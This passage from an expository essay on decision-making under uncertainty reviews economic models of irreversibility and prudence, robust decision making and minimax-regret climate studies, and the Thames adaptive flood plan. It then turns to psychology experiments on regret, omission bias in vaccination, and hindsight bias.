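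*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses one of Epstein's examples, in which a firm must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can replace machines easily enough, the firm buys fewer machines when it expects to learn the price. Otherwise it buys more, because with too few machines it could not profit from a high price. The order of events and the irreversible step are the same in both cases, so irreversibility alone does not determine whether the prospect of learning leads the firm to buy more machines or fewer.

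### The prudence condition

Epstein's condition is hard to apply, because it concerns the solution of a problem that has yet to be solved. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, derived a condition on people's attitudes to risk instead. In their model, a society consumes a good that may prove toxic. A fraction δ of first-period consumption c₁ remains harmful in the second period, when the society consumes c₂. Each unit of the accumulated total does damage x, which nobody knows at first. Scientists report some news about x between the periods, and the society then chooses c₂. At the start, it chooses c₁ to maximise

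u(c₁) + E[max E(v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) | news)],

where the maximum is over c₂, and u and v are the utilities of the two periods. Precaution means a lower c₁. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that face the same risk and hold the same initial beliefs, but expect different amounts of scientific progress. If the one that expects more progress consumes less in the first period, the prospect of learning has brought prevention forward.

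The answer depends on two properties of v:

absolute risk aversion: A = −v″/v′

absolute prudence: P = −v‴/v″

Risk aversion measures how much a person dislikes a gamble, while prudence, which the economist Miles Kimball introduced in 1990, measures how strongly a person saves more when future income becomes riskier. Someone may strongly dislike a gamble without wanting to prepare for it. Gollier and colleagues find that the prospect of better information brings prevention forward only if prudence exceeds twice absolute risk aversion (P > 2A).

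Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, meaning that people's attitude to a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption does not change as they get richer. Marginal utility is then v′ = c^(−γ), where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Differentiating gives A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c. The condition P > 2A becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or

γ < 1.

This requirement is demanding, because only a society with γ below one would accept an even chance of doubling or halving all of its consumption. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that explaining why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds would require a value of about 30. If γ is above one, a society that expects better science should, in this model, consume *more* of the suspect good now.

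The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much the society consumes now. Better information will let the society match its later consumption to the true danger, so on average it expects to be better off and has less reason to make sacrifices now for its future self. Gollier and colleagues call this the wealth effect, and its strength depends on A. But the society's future also becomes more variable, because it will cut back sharply after bad news and consume freely after good news. A prudent society prepares for that variability by consuming less now. This is the precautionary effect, and its strength depends on P. The society consumes less now only if the precautionary effect is larger than the wealth effect, so positive prudence is not enough.

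The condition P > 2A settles whether learning favours caution for a family of utility functions that includes those with constant relative risk aversion. It also settles this when the risk is small, or when the damage can take only two values, such as "none" and "severe". Gollier and colleagues show that outside that family one can always construct one case where learning favours caution and another where it favours the reverse. Whether precaution is justified then depends on the shape of the particular risk as well as on attitudes to risk.

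In the model so far, the society can offset high consumption in the first period with a cut of any size in the second. Gollier and colleagues then add irreversibility by assuming that second-period consumption cannot fall below zero, so the society cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. They simulate the model with damage of either 0.8 or 1.15 per unit and with news of varying reliability.

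| Coefficient γ | Effect of better information if the harm is reversible | Effect if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | consumption now falls from 10 to 4 | it falls from 10 to below 2 |
| 1 | none | it falls once the news is reliable enough |
| 2 | consumption now rises | it falls over one range of reliability and rises over another |

Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution in the first row and creates a case for it in the second. In the third, it works against the wealth effect, and neither effect is stronger in all cases. Many climate models of the 1990s used logarithmic utility, which corresponds to γ = 1, and learning made little difference to policy in them. Gollier and colleagues suspect that the choice of utility function partly explains this.

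Narain and colleagues object that the condition is sufficient for caution but not necessary. This seems right for a particular decision, which may favour caution even when the condition fails. Gollier and colleagues want a result that covers every possible improvement in information, which requires a stronger condition. Narain and colleagues also think that the real exceptions to the irreversibility effect are special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* similarly argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but finds that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. A high γ implies that reluctance in the standard model, so the two sides disagree more about how common the exceptions are than about where they lie.

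Henry and Henry (2002) raise a deeper objection in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*. Gollier and colleagues assume that society has a single probability distribution, which it updates as news arrives. Henry and Henry reply that the principle is about the lack of such a distribution, and that it would matter even if nobody expected to learn anything. In their framework, science may support only a range, for example a probability of disaster between 1% and 5%. They define a non-precautionary planner as one who ignores any option whose results science cannot assign a definite probability, and show that for a wide class of preferences this planner does worse than it could. Their argument fits deep uncertainty better than the prudence condition does. It implies that planners should not ignore ambiguous options, but it does not establish when they should act.

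### Irreversible harm and sunk cost

A protective measure can be as hard to undo as the harm it is meant to prevent. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that most business investment is largely irreversible, because a firm cannot get its money back, so waiting for information is valuable. The same holds for a government that orders power companies to replace their coal plants. The OECD notes that climate policy involves both unrecoverable costs of action and irreversible warming. The costs create an option value for delaying regulation, and the warming creates one for delaying emissions. An analyst who counts only one of these values can justify either regulating later or regulating now, depending on which one is counted.

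Climate economists in the 1990s found that sunk costs could outweigh the case for acting early. Gollier and colleagues describe Charles Kolstad's 1996 model, in which a society that has invested in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low cannot quickly run down its equipment. Kolstad assumed that a society has to control at least as much of its emissions in the next period as in the present one, which makes expecting to learn a reason to control less now. Alistair and David Ulph showed in 1997 that the prospect of learning may justify higher emissions today even in a textbook model of global warming where the harm is irreversible. Their result does not depend on sunk equipment and is closer to the wealth effect. Both results are counterexamples to a general rule, and do not show that early climate policy was a mistake.

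The table gives a rough way to compare the two irreversibilities. The expected cost of acting too late is pd, and the expected cost of being stuck with a needless measure is (1 − p)s. With the late fallback and no repeal, s and d are both 10, so irreversible harm is the bigger concern only if p is above 0.5. If the authority could recover nine-tenths of its cost, s would be 1, and that threshold would fall to about 0.09. If the fallback were as good and as cheap as the early measure, d would be zero, and there would be no reason to act before the risk was confirmed.

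An irreversible step also matters only if someone might later want to reverse it. In the simulations by Gollier and colleagues, the limit on removing the toxic stock changed nothing when the news was weak, because no message was alarming enough to make society want to remove any of it. The same applies to sunk costs. A government that makes factories install filters loses little by being unable to sell them if they also prevent ordinary smog, since it would keep them anyway. But if it closes an industry and the workers leave, the industry will not return when there is good news about the hazard. The case for early action is therefore strongest when the authority would wish it had allowed less pollution if the news were bad, and would have little to undo if the news were good.

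It also matters whether waiting will produce any evidence. Some harms give early signs, but others show up only when they happen, and an authority facing one of the latter gets no option value from delay. People who call a harm "irreversible" often skip these questions, and the word is imprecise. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. Reversibility also has degrees. A cleared forest may grow back with different species, and a repealed rule may leave behind the offices that enforced it. The useful quantities are the cost of reversing a decision and the chance of wanting to. Economists have since approached the timing of AI regulation in the same way.

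### Following a precautionary rule over time

All these models assume that the authority carries out its plan, using the fallback when the evidence arrives, repealing the measure if the risk is disproved, and keeping it otherwise. Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, doubts that someone who follows a precautionary principle will carry out such a plan. Such principles typically call for precaution when a possible harm is likely and severe enough to pass a threshold. But the risks that pass it usually build up from many small steps, none of which would pass it alone.

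Suppose a principle forbids any activity with more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, and each year of using a technology carries a 1% chance. Someone who checks one year at a time will always find the technology permissible, though the chance of catastrophe over ten years is about 9.6%. The principle has to apply to the whole series of choices to have any effect. Thoma calls such a principle diachronic, meaning that it constrains conduct over time. A diachronic version would allow five years of use, with a total risk of 4.9%, and forbid a sixth.

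Thoma argues that diachronic principles themselves invite procrastination. Principles in treaties and statutes rarely set a sharp threshold such as 5%. They refer instead to "serious" threats, and one more year never makes the difference between a threat that is serious and one that isn't, so the user can always plan to stop next year. The other difficulty is bygone risk. After five years without a catastrophe, the 4.9% risk is in the past, and the sixth year carries a risk of only 1%. A user who looks only forward will conclude each year that the count can start again.

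Ignoring past risk is not obviously irrational. Someone who minimises expected loss weighs each year's 1% risk against that year's benefit, and having survived the earlier years makes no difference. If the benefit justified the first year, it also justifies the sixth. The problem arises only under rules that set a threshold for total risk, and only for risks that end when the year does. In the model of Gollier and colleagues, past consumption leaves a stock that is still toxic, so a forward-looking authority has good reason to count it. Carbon dioxide persists in this way, but a year of safely operating a dangerous plant mostly leaves no such hazard behind.

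One remedy is a cap on risky actions that nobody can adjust for a fixed period. Martimort and Guillouet define the precautionary principle this way in *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle*, and ask when it is worth having. Such a cap would stop the authority from deciding afresh each year. It would also rule out early repeal, which raises the break-even probability in the table from one third back to one half. Planners who work with adaptive policies prefer to allow revision and fix in advance what evidence would trigger it.

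Whether a lock is worthwhile depends on how likely the authority is to lapse and what it could still do afterwards. Suppose it might abandon the measure halfway, after spending 5 and preventing nothing, even though the risk is real. If it can still use the late fallback, it loses 175 instead of 160. With a one-in-three probability of harm, the lock is worthwhile only if the authority would lapse more than two-thirds of the time. Without a fallback, the authority loses 205, and the lock is worthwhile if the authority would lapse more than about 22% of the time.

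## Simulations that test policies across many futures

The four-cell table has only two states of the world. A real hazard may involve a dozen uncertain quantities, too many for an authority to work out a threshold by hand. A computer can run each policy through thousands of combinations of those quantities and record where the policy does badly.

### How robust decision making works

Robust decision making is the method that RAND analysts used in their study of terrorism insurance. Lempert and colleagues start from the policies rather than from a best-estimate future, and the work goes through five steps:

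1. The parties agree on the goals, the policies to compare, the quantities they are unsure of and a model that links them.
2. Analysts run every policy through many futures. A future is one full set of values for the uncertain quantities, and nobody has to say how likely it is.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails to meet the goals.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions and run it again.
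5. They set out the trade-offs between the remaining policies, so that people with different views of the odds can compare them.

In each future, analysts calculate a policy's regret as the gap between its result and the best result that any tested policy achieves there. They can then summarise the policy's regrets by the largest one or by the share of futures in which regret is tolerably small.

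In the running example, suppose the authority does not know whether the risk is real, whether the loss would be 100, 200 or 400, or whether the full measure's effectiveness is 0.04, 0.10 or 0.25. That makes ten futures, nine in which the risk is real and one in which it is not. The full measure costs 10, and the cheaper one costs 3 and prevents four-fifths as much loss.

| Future | Regret of waiting | Regret of the full measure | Regret of the cheaper measure |
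|---|---|---|---|
| Risk not real | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Loss 100, effectiveness 0.04 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Loss 100, effectiveness 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Loss 100, effectiveness 0.25 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Loss 200, effectiveness 0.04 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Loss 200, effectiveness 0.10 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Loss 200, effectiveness 0.25 | 40 | 0 | 3 |
| Loss 400, effectiveness 0.04 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Loss 400, effectiveness 0.10 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
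| Loss 400, effectiveness 0.25 | 90 | 0 | 13 |

The largest regret is 90 for waiting, 13 for the cheaper measure and 10 for the full one, so minimax regret favours the full measure. An authority that can tolerate a regret of 3 would choose the cheaper measure, because it stays within that limit in nine of the ten futures, compared with five for the full measure and two for waiting. Both standards could be called robust, but they lead to different policies.

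The cheaper measure does badly only when the harm is very large and the full measure works well. The policy could therefore be revised to start with the cheaper measure and add the full one, for another 7, if the evidence points to that combination. If the evidence arrives in time, the revised policy's regret never exceeds 3.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) uses a simulated lake to compare several ways of making such a choice. A town gains from development that adds phosphorus to the lake. If the phosphorus rises above a level the town does not know, the water turns cloudy and may stay that way.

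A university exercise, ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), sets out the model and reruns part of it. Each year the lake keeps a fifth of its phosphorus and receives a natural inflow averaging 0.1, plus whatever the town adds. When the level is above the threshold, the lake also recycles 0.25 a year. Without pollution, a cloudy lake would therefore settle at (0.25 + 0.1)/0.8, or about 0.44. This means that a cloudy lake with a threshold of 0.6 clears when the town stops polluting, but one with a threshold of 0.3 stays cloudy whatever the town does.

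The town gains one unit of utility for each unit of pollution, loses 10 for each year the lake is cloudy, and loses a small amount whenever it has to cut back. It discounts future utility at 3% a year. Its policy has three settings: the pollution it allows at first, the most it will add each year, and a safety margin below the estimated threshold. Evidence from nearby lakes puts the threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, with a best estimate of about 0.8.

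If the town trusts that estimate completely, it maximises expected utility by starting pollution at 0.31 and increasing it by up to 0.027 a year. This works well if the threshold is 0.9. If the threshold is 0.3, the phosphorus reaches about 0.435 in the first year and the lake tips. The town then revises its estimate and cuts pollution sharply, but too late.

The rerun compares this strategy with a cautious one that starts at 0.01, grows by 0.01 a year and keeps about twice the safety margin. If the threshold is 0.3, the regret from following the expected-utility strategy is about 293, which is most of the loss from a lake that stays cloudy for a century. If the threshold is 0.9, the regret from following the cautious strategy is about 8, roughly half of what the town could have gained. These figures are best read as an illustration, because they come from only two strategies and the rerun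 did not reproduce every result in the original paper.

Lempert and Collins tested three ideas of robustness. One gives up some performance under the best estimate in return for less sensitivity to its being wrong. It scores each strategy by

V = z × (expected regret if the best estimate is right) + (1 − z) × (expected regret in the worst case),

where z is the town's confidence in the estimate. A town that sets z at 1 is maximising expected utility. One that sets it at 0 looks only at the worst case, as a strict reading of the precautionary principle would have it do. With the two strategies in the rerun, the town should accept the expected-utility strategy only if it thinks the odds in favour of its estimate are better than about 37 to 1. That is the break-even calculation again: 8/(8 + 293) gives a threshold of about 2.7% for the dangerous case.

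The second idea, which analysts call satisficing, is to find a strategy that does acceptably well in as many futures as possible. Lempert and Collins treated a regret of 12 or less as acceptable, a cut-off that ENGS 199.20 calls arbitrary. In the rerun, the expected-utility strategy fails this test when the threshold is below 0.6, while the cautious strategy passes at every threshold tested. The third idea is to keep options open, so the town can change course as it learns more.

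Lempert and Collins arrived at similar strategies with all three ideas. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and the town has a rich enough set of alternatives. With only the two strategies above, the town has to go to one extreme or the other. A third strategy with a regret of 3 if the threshold is 0.9 and 40 if it is 0.3 would have the lowest score at any odds between about 8 to 1 and 84 to 1.

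Maximising expected utility can also perform badly in other studies of the same lake problem. *The Lake Problem*, a guide to this literature, reports that Peterson, Carpenter and Brock showed in 2003 that it can make the lake collapse periodically when the threshold is uncertain. In *Many objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (2015), the expected-utility strategy deteriorates severely on every objective under deep uncertainty. That paper also argues against combining phosphorus levels and economic benefits into a single score, which can hide the trade-off between them.

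The model assumes the regret asymmetry, since a cloudy year means a loss of 10 units, while the pollution that the town could safely allow brings in less than one unit a year. The results therefore don't show that caution generally sacrifices little. They do show how confident the town would have to be to ignore the asymmetry, and how much a better set of options would help.

### Minimax regret in climate policy

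McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, extended the comparison of decision criteria from the lake model to an integrated assessment model, which combines models of the climate and the economy. Manski and his colleagues used a simpler model of this kind to find the minimax-regret policy.

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, used six climate models that project between 1.57°C and 2.44°C of warming for each trillion tonnes of carbon emitted. Climate scientists often average such models, but Manski and colleagues saw no convincing basis for weighting them. For each model, they calculated the schedule of emission cuts that minimized the combined cost of the cuts and the damage from warming. They then calculated how much more each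 schedule would cost than the best one if a different model were correct. They discounted future costs at 5% a year throughout.

Minimax regret selects the schedule that is best under FIO, the third least sensitive of the six models. By the paper's definition, that schedule's largest regret is 0.021% of the discounted value of future world output. The working paper gives 0.017%, which is the largest regret across schedules when FIO is the *true* model, but the choice of schedule is the same. Maximin would select the schedule for the most sensitive model, with a largest regret of 0.049%.

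The regret asymmetry in this exercise is small. Planning for the least sensitive model when the most sensitive is true has a regret of 0.066, compared with 0.049 for the opposite mistake. With a 5% discount rate, cutting too little is only about a third worse than cutting too much.

The asymmetry becomes much larger when the discount rate is also uncertain. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) kept the six climate models and combined each with seven discount rates from 1% to 7%, giving 42 possible states of the world. A dollar of damage a century from now counts for about 37 cents today at a 1% rate, but only about a tenth of a cent at 7%. The rate depends partly on future economic growth, which is a factual matter, and partly on how much weight people give to later generations, which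 is a moral one. DeCanio and colleagues compared 43 policies, consisting of the best schedule of cuts for each state and a policy of no cuts at all.

| Policy | Largest regret (% of discounted future world output) |
|---|---|
| No cuts | 44.2 |
| Laxest schedule (7% rate, least sensitive model) | 13.5 |
| Strictest schedule (1% rate, most sensitive model) | 0.526 |
| Minimax-regret schedule (2% rate, second most sensitive model) | 0.273 |

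The chosen schedule balances the risk of cutting too little against the risk of cutting too much. If the right rate is 1% and climate sensitivity is at the top of the models' range, the schedule cuts too little and its regret is 0.273. If the right rate is 4% and sensitivity is at the bottom of the range, it cuts too much and its regret is 0.270. DeCanio and colleagues repeated the analysis with nine combinations of abatement cost and climate damage. The rule selected a schedule based on a 2% rate every time, and the highest possible warming under the chosen schedule stayed below 2°C in seven of the nine.

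The worst regret of doing nothing is 84 times that of the strictest schedule, almost entirely because of the low discount rates. If the right rate is 5%, the strictest schedule has a larger regret than doing nothing under four of the six climate models. The simulation is therefore a strong reason for early cuts for anyone who thinks a rate of 1% might be right, but a much weaker one for anyone who is sure it isn't.

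DeCanio and colleagues hope that minimax regret can help people with incompatible values to agree, since it limits how far the policy can fall short by anyone's standards. But the regrets for each discount rate are calculated at that rate, so comparing them means treating a loss measured at a patient person's low rate as equivalent to one measured at an impatient person's high rate. Someone who favours a high rate has no obvious reason to accept that equivalence.

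### The cost of a short delay

*A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, 1992) compared moderate and aggressive programmes for cutting emissions in the first decade. After that, policymakers would know more and could switch to the cheapest path that kept warming below a chosen limit. The study found that the cost of delaying cuts by ten years was modest. It did not examine the cost of never cutting emissions.

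The results differ mainly because the 1992 study includes a late fallback and the minimax-regret studies do not. Manski and his colleagues assume that the planner commits to a schedule at the start and never updates it, however much the science improves. A planner who chooses no cuts therefore makes none for centuries, even as warming under one of the middle climate models heads towards 14.7°C. The regret of 44.2 comes from never making cuts, so it does not measure the regret from waiting for better evidence.

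The two approaches also treat damage differently. With a fixed limit on warming, two paths that stay within the limit differ only in the cost of cutting emissions. In the minimax-regret model, every fraction of a degree causes damage, and at a 1% discount rate the damage in later centuries still counts heavily. The minimax-regret studies start from a high-emissions baseline, which makes inaction look worse.

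The 1992 result depends on the correction taking place. If the government procrastinates as Thoma describes, repeated ten-year delays can result in the path with no cuts, which is a reason to decide in advance what would end the delay.

### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

Planners who use adaptive pathways settle that question at the start. They take cheap steps first and postpone larger ones until conditions named in the plan arise. For each measure, they estimate the point at which it would stop working. They then work backwards to find the trigger, the earlier point at which work on the next measure must start.

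Suppose a sea wall works until the sea has risen by 50 cm, and replacing it takes 15 years. The authority has to commit to replacing it by the time the rise reaches 35 cm if the sea is rising by 1 cm a year, but by 20 cm if it is rising by 2 cm a year. At the faster rate, a fixed trigger of 35 cm would come seven and a half years too late. The authority therefore needs to monitor the rate of change as well as the level.

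The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012 to manage flood risk in London and along the tidal Thames. Nobody could say how far the sea would rise by the end of the century, and a new barrier built for the worst case would have been very expensive and might have proved unnecessary. The plan instead began with maintaining and improving the existing defences and keeping land free for later ones. It left the choice of a long-term replacement, possibly including a new barrier, for later in the century.

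The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, peak surge tides, river flows, the condition of the defences and development on the flood plain. It reviews the plan regularly and can bring a measure forward or delay it. After the ten-year review, it published an updated plan in 2023 that requires higher defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 2050, 15 years earlier than originally planned. Higher walls there let the barrier stay open on more tides, which reduces the strain on it. The agency now intends to choose the long-term option by 2040.

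The change of date is encouraging because it came more than 40 years before the original deadline. But a later government still has to pay for the walls, so the change does not show that the whole system works.

The Thames also suits this approach unusually well. The sea rises slowly, gauges measure it, and the next step uses engineering that people already understand. The lake is a much harder case. In Lempert and Collins's model, the town gets good information about the threshold only when the phosphorus is close to it, so a trigger based on that information may come after the lake has tipped. Adaptive pathways need a signal that leaves enough time to respond before the harm occurs.

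### Which futures the analyst includes

The main criticism of all these methods is that the results depend on which futures the analyst includes. In the running example, the full measure has a regret of 3 or less in five of the ten futures, and waiting does in two. If an analyst adds ten more futures in which the risk is not real, perhaps by varying some unrelated quantity, waiting has a regret of 3 or less in 12 of the 20, and the full measure in only 5. Counting futures treats them as equally likely, so it brings back a probability that nobody has defended.

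Looking at the largest regret avoids this problem, because duplicates make no difference. But a single extreme future can then determine the answer. DeCanio and colleagues published all their regrets, so a reader can remove the lowest discount rates and apply the rule again:

| Rates included | Schedule chosen | Its largest regret | Largest regret of no cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 7% | 2% rate | 0.273 | 44.2 |
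| 2% to 7% | 3% rate | 0.133 | 7.4 |
| 3% to 7% | 4% rate | 0.072 | 2.1 |

Each time, the rule favours a schedule based on a rate one percentage point above the lowest in the range. DeCanio and colleagues describe their result as a new reason to use a rate of about 2%, but it seems to depend heavily on their decision to start the range at 1%. They chose 1% partly as an approximation of zero, a rate that some economists defend but at which the model has no solution.

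Simulations also cannot include futures nobody has thought of, and Manski and colleagues say that no finite set of climate models covers these "unknown unknowns". Their calculation assumes that one of the six models is right. It also considers only schedules that are best under one of those models, so a compromise schedule might have done better.

Defenders of robust decision making reply that a conventional forecast has the same weakness in a worse form, since it relies on one future or one set of probabilities. The comparison is fair, but it does not improve a badly chosen set of futures. A stronger reply is that the method is most useful for describing where a policy fails. For example, the cheaper measure does badly if the loss is near 400 and the full measure's effectiveness is near 0.25. That remains true however many other futures the analyst adds, and people can then argue about whether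 those conditions are plausible.

Another reply concerns who decides what goes into the model. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, point out that people in a dispute often disagree about the problem as well as the solution, while most quantitative tools assume a single framing. They use the lake model again to show how robust decision making can work with several framings. In the simple version of the model, for example, someone who cares mainly about jobs might reject the assumption that a cloudy year costs 10. Running the policies under that person's assumptions too would show whether the disagreement affects the choice of policy, though it would not help anyone whose assumptions were left out.

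An analyst can also check which conclusions hold when some futures are removed. In the climate table, removing some futures changes the preferred discount rate, but the case against making no cuts still holds. Even if only the 7% rate is left, never cutting has a larger maximum regret than any schedule designed for that rate. The published simulations therefore support some abatement much more firmly than they support any particular amount.

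## Experiments on how people feel and judge regret

Regret in the simulations is the gap between calculated results. An official who waited and turned out to be wrong also has to live with the decision and answer for it. Arguments for early action often assume that this official will feel much worse than one who raised a false alarm. Psychologists have studied such feelings since the early 1980s. In their experiments, felt regret depends on the size of the loss, whether the person acted, and what other people would have expected in that situation.

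### When people regret acting more

In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors. Paul owned shares in company A, considered switching to company B and decided against it. George owned shares in company B and switched to company A. Each would have been $1,200 better off with the other choice, so their calculated regrets are equal. Yet *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) reports that a large majority of participants thought George would feel more regret. Psychologists call this the action effect. Kahneman and Tversky argued that doing nothing is the normal course, so it is easy to imagine George keeping his shares, and that a bad outcome hurts more when it is easy to imagine avoiding it.

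The effect would work against precaution, because an authority that pays for a needless measure is in George's position. In the running example, the calculated regrets are 40 for waiting and 10 for acting. For the effect to cancel this asymmetry, people would have to feel each unit of regret from acting four times as intensely as each unit from waiting.

George had abandoned his own earlier choice, whereas an authority that regulates a new hazard may be starting from nothing. *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action* (Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub, 2023) tested whether this difference affects regret, using 215 Iranian volunteers, of whom 162 passed the comprehension checks. Some read about people who switched from one company, course, job or party to another, and others read about people who began with none. When the outcome was bad, participants attributed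 more regret to action than to inaction in the switching stories, by a little over half a standard deviation (d = 0.58). In the other stories the effect was only 0.16 and could easily have been chance. With about 40 people in each of these groups, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect for actions that start from nothing.

### Choices about vaccination

Vaccination is closer to precaution than share dealing is, because it means accepting a small, certain exposure to avoid a larger possible harm. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 undergraduates that a disease kills 10 children in 10,000 and that a vaccine prevents it completely but has side effects that kill some children. They asked how many deaths from side effects a government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Any figure below 10 saves lives overall, but 23% of the students would tolerate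 no deaths, 57% gave a figure between 1 and 8, and only 9% gave 9 or 10. The rest gave no usable answer.

Ritov and Baron call this omission bias, a tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. When the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, the share of students who would tolerate 9 deaths rose to 47%. Many students seem to have objected to killing a child who would otherwise have lived, even if more children survived overall.

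A second experiment used 28 students, four of whom Ritov and Baron excluded for misunderstanding the task. The disease again killed 10 in 10,000, and the students gave the highest death rate they would accept among vaccinated children.

| What the students read | Average limit for their own child | Average limit for a law |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Some children are susceptible to death from the disease | 5.5 | 6.3 |
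| Some children are susceptible to death from the vaccine | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with a body chemical named as the cause | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| The vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails | 7.1 | 6.8 |

No test could identify the susceptible children, and the students knew that the disease's overall death rate was the same in every case, so the extra information was useless for the decision. It still made them more reluctant to vaccinate when it concerned the vaccine, while similar information about the disease made no significant difference. If this carries over to policy, drawing attention to what nobody knows about a precaution will delay it, but emphasizing unknowns about the hazard may do little to speed up the precaution.

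An average limit of 5.5 means the students treated one death from the vaccine as about as bad as 1.8 deaths from the disease. An authority that gave the same extra weight to the cost of its own measure would count that cost as 18 instead of 10 in the running example, and its break-even probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.36.

Connolly and Reb (2003) dispute this reading in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*. They gave a questionnaire to 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults, and a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate when the risks from the disease and the vaccine were balanced. A general preference for inaction should have produced the opposite result. Two further experiments identified problems with the earlier response measures that could make a majority look opposed to vaccination when it was not. People's intentions were related to the regret they expected to feel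 if either choice turned out badly, which led some to favour the vaccine and others to oppose it. When asked for their reasons, few people mentioned action or inaction.

Ritov and Baron themselves wrote that most of their subjects showed no bias but a substantial minority did. That is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, where only 9% accepted close to the full risk, unless some of the low answers reflected other worries, such as a dislike of compulsion. Later evidence supports a moderate effect. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a 2022 meta-analysis, pooled 49 results from 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), though there was some sign that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger in judgments of morality and blame than in decisions, so omission bias may affect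 how people judge an official's choice more than what they would choose in the official's place.

### When people regret waiting more

The action effect can reverse after something has already gone wrong. Zeelenberg and colleagues asked 165 Dutch students about two football coaches whose teams had each lost 4–0. One coach then fielded three new players and the other kept the same team, and both lost the next match 3–0. Of the 55 students who read this version, 37 thought the coach who changed nothing would feel more regret. In other versions, the teams had won their previous match or the story did not mention one. Zeelenberg and colleagues repeated the comparison in two further experiments, for a total of 390 students.

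| Previous match | More regret for the coach who changed the team | More regret for the coach who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost | 31% | 69% |

In one of these experiments, 75 students also rated the coaches on seven-point scales. After an earlier defeat, the average responsibility rating was 5.2 for the coach who kept his team and 3.2 for the one who changed it. Regret ratings were also higher for the coach who kept his team. When Zeelenberg and colleagues controlled for responsibility, the earlier result no longer had a separate effect on regret. A further experiment with 100 students showed that an earlier defeat matters only if the coach could learn something from it. When an amateur team had lost to another amateur team, 38 of 50 students attributed more regret to the coach who changed nothing. When it had lost to professionals, only 27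 of 50 did.

People may therefore regret ignoring a warning only if it resembles the present danger. An authority that has already seen one episode of harm from a similar source is like the coach who lost to an equally strong team. If the hazard has no precedent, the authority is more like the coach with no previous match, whom most people expected to regret action more than inaction.

Social expectations can have a similar effect. In *Norm theory and the action-effect*, Feldman and Albarracín gave 76 Americans the story of the two investors again, now as traders at a financial firm. Of those told that the firm valued caution, 88% thought the trader who switched would feel more regret, compared with 72% of those told nothing about the firm's values and 56% of those told that it valued initiative. The description of the firm did not convince everyone, since 48% of those told that it valued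 initiative still thought it would prefer the trader who had stayed put. In two of the three later experiments, a norm of action reversed the effect.

*Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* (Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig, 2023) combined 59 results from 13 papers. Keeping the status quo lowered regret by 0.45 standard deviations, but after an earlier bad outcome it raised regret by 1.40. The second figure comes from only four results, all from hypothetical scenarios, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size. Han and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the full set of studies.

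Their analysis found that keeping the status quo had a reliable effect on regret, but merely failing to act did not. Debates about precaution tend to merge the two because they often coincide, but someone who does nothing while an energy supplier moves them to a worse tariff has not kept the status quo. Similarly, an authority that waits while a hazard grows is allowing a change, so people may attribute more regret to it than to someone who leaves a stable situation alone.

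Time may shift regret towards inaction too. In the 1990s Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued that people regret their actions more in the short term, but regret what they failed to do more when they look back over their lives. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a 2022 replication in which three of the repeated studies supported the pattern, with weaker effects, and one did not.

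After bad news, the way a choice is described can affect what people choose. Across four experiments on whether to put more into a failing project, Feldman and Wong found that people were more willing to do so, by 0.37 standard deviations, when continuing was described as action and cutting back as inaction. A government responding to a disaster may therefore prefer whichever option its advisers describe as action, whether or not it works.

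### Judging a decision after the risk is confirmed

People who judge an official usually know how things turned out. Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) that this knowledge changes their view of what was foreseeable, an effect called hindsight bias. Participants read about an 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings, and asked them all how likely each ending had been. People gave a higher probability to the ending they believed had happened, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

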